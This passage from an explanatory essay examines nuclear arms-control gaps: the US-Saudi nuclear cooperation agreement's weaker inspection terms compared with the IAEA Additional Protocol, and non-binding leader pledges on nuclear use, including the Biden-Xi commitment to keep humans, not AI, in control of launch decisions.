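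| | Standard IAEA inspections | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors go | Sites with declared nuclear material | Also workshops, mines and laboratories without such material | Extra checks only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
| Short-notice visits | Limited | Yes | 24 hours' notice, or two if inspectors are already there |
| Suspected secret sites | Special inspections, which North Korea refused | Inspectors can ask for access to resolve questions | No clear right of access |

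If a visit to a covered site does not settle a question, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA about what to do next. The Arms Control Association therefore argues that the agreement is better at detecting diversion of American-supplied material than at finding a secret programme. This is a serious weakness because a government can keep its declared material in order while working on a bomb elsewhere, as Iraq did for years.

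Before Saudi Arabia could get an enrichment plant under the agreement, the two governments would spend two years studying whether one made sense. A plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5% and, after a further study, to 20%. Reaching either level takes most of the work needed to make weapons-grade material. In the example of a thousand atoms, 992 have to be removed to reach weapons grade, and 860 of those are already gone at 5% and 965 at 20%.

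According to press reports, Americans might run the plant as a "black box" that keeps Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. That would slow the spread of knowledge, but a ruler who broke with Washington could seize the plant. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that if the study rejected an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years.

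The administration defends its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia on commercial and strategic grounds. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises billions of dollars of business and "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise sell the kingdom the same technology with fewer conditions. Neither country has yet supplied it with enrichment technology, and both accept guidelines that discourage such sales to countries without the Additional Protocol. But those guidelines are not binding, and the United States has now weakened them.

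An American presence at Saudi plants is better than no outside presence. But the second claim, about the highest standards, is untrue, because a higher standard exists and Washington used to demand it. Iran's negotiators can also ask why they should accept the protocol when their rival does not have to.

The agreement would last 30 years, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), and nobody can know who will rule Saudi Arabia by then. The United States took a similar risk with Iran. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the shah in 1957 and supplied the country's first research reactor in 1967. Revolutionaries overthrew the shah in 1979, and their government inherited the reactor and the scientists. Inspection rules cannot depend on who is in power, so it is safer to write them for the worst ruler who might plausibly inherit the equipment.

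As of early December, the agreement was due to take effect within weeks unless both houses of Congress voted to block it. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought such a vote unlikely. Trump has also set the condition that Saudi Arabia establish relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords, but this is not in the agreement's text and would not add any inspections.

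### Promises about use

None of this restrains the nine leaders whose states already have nuclear weapons. The only international measures that address their decisions directly are promises.

In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022) also limits the purpose of nuclear weapons to defence, deterring aggression and preventing war. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen.

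The five also promised to strengthen their measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". A nuclear strike ordered by a president is authorized and intended even if it is unjustified, so even fully keeping this promise would not reduce the danger from a single leader.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin repeated the sentence about nuclear war when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentiment 41 years earlier, and that the new text does not name any current war.

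Such statements have a little value, because an adviser who wants to talk a leader out of a strike can remind him that he signed one. Talks on nuclear risks might produce firmer commitments. But the statements let each leader decide what counts as defence, and no one can check whether he means what he signed.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, forbids its members to have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host anyone else's. If all nine nuclear states joined and complied, no leader would have a weapon to launch, which was also the aim in 1946. None has joined. The treaty may strengthen the view that nuclear weapons are unacceptable, but so far it binds only states without them. It also leaves open who would verify that a nuclear state had dismantled its last warhead, and a leader who secretly kept ten would have enormous power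 over everyone else.

In the newest promise, made in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but this was the first time China had made one with the United States.

The promise addresses a real danger. A system that launched on its own could turn a false alarm into a war in seconds, with nobody to question the alarm as Yeltsin and his advisers could in 1995. But the statement is not a treaty and has no inspectors, and it would be very hard to verify what software another country runs in its command centres. It also doesn't cover AI that helps detect an attack or recommends a response, so a leader could still make the final decision himself based on a machine's mistake.

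Most importantly, the promise leaves the decision to a person but does not restrain that person. Xi or an American president could order a nuclear strike in a rage, against the advice of everyone in the room, without breaking the promise.
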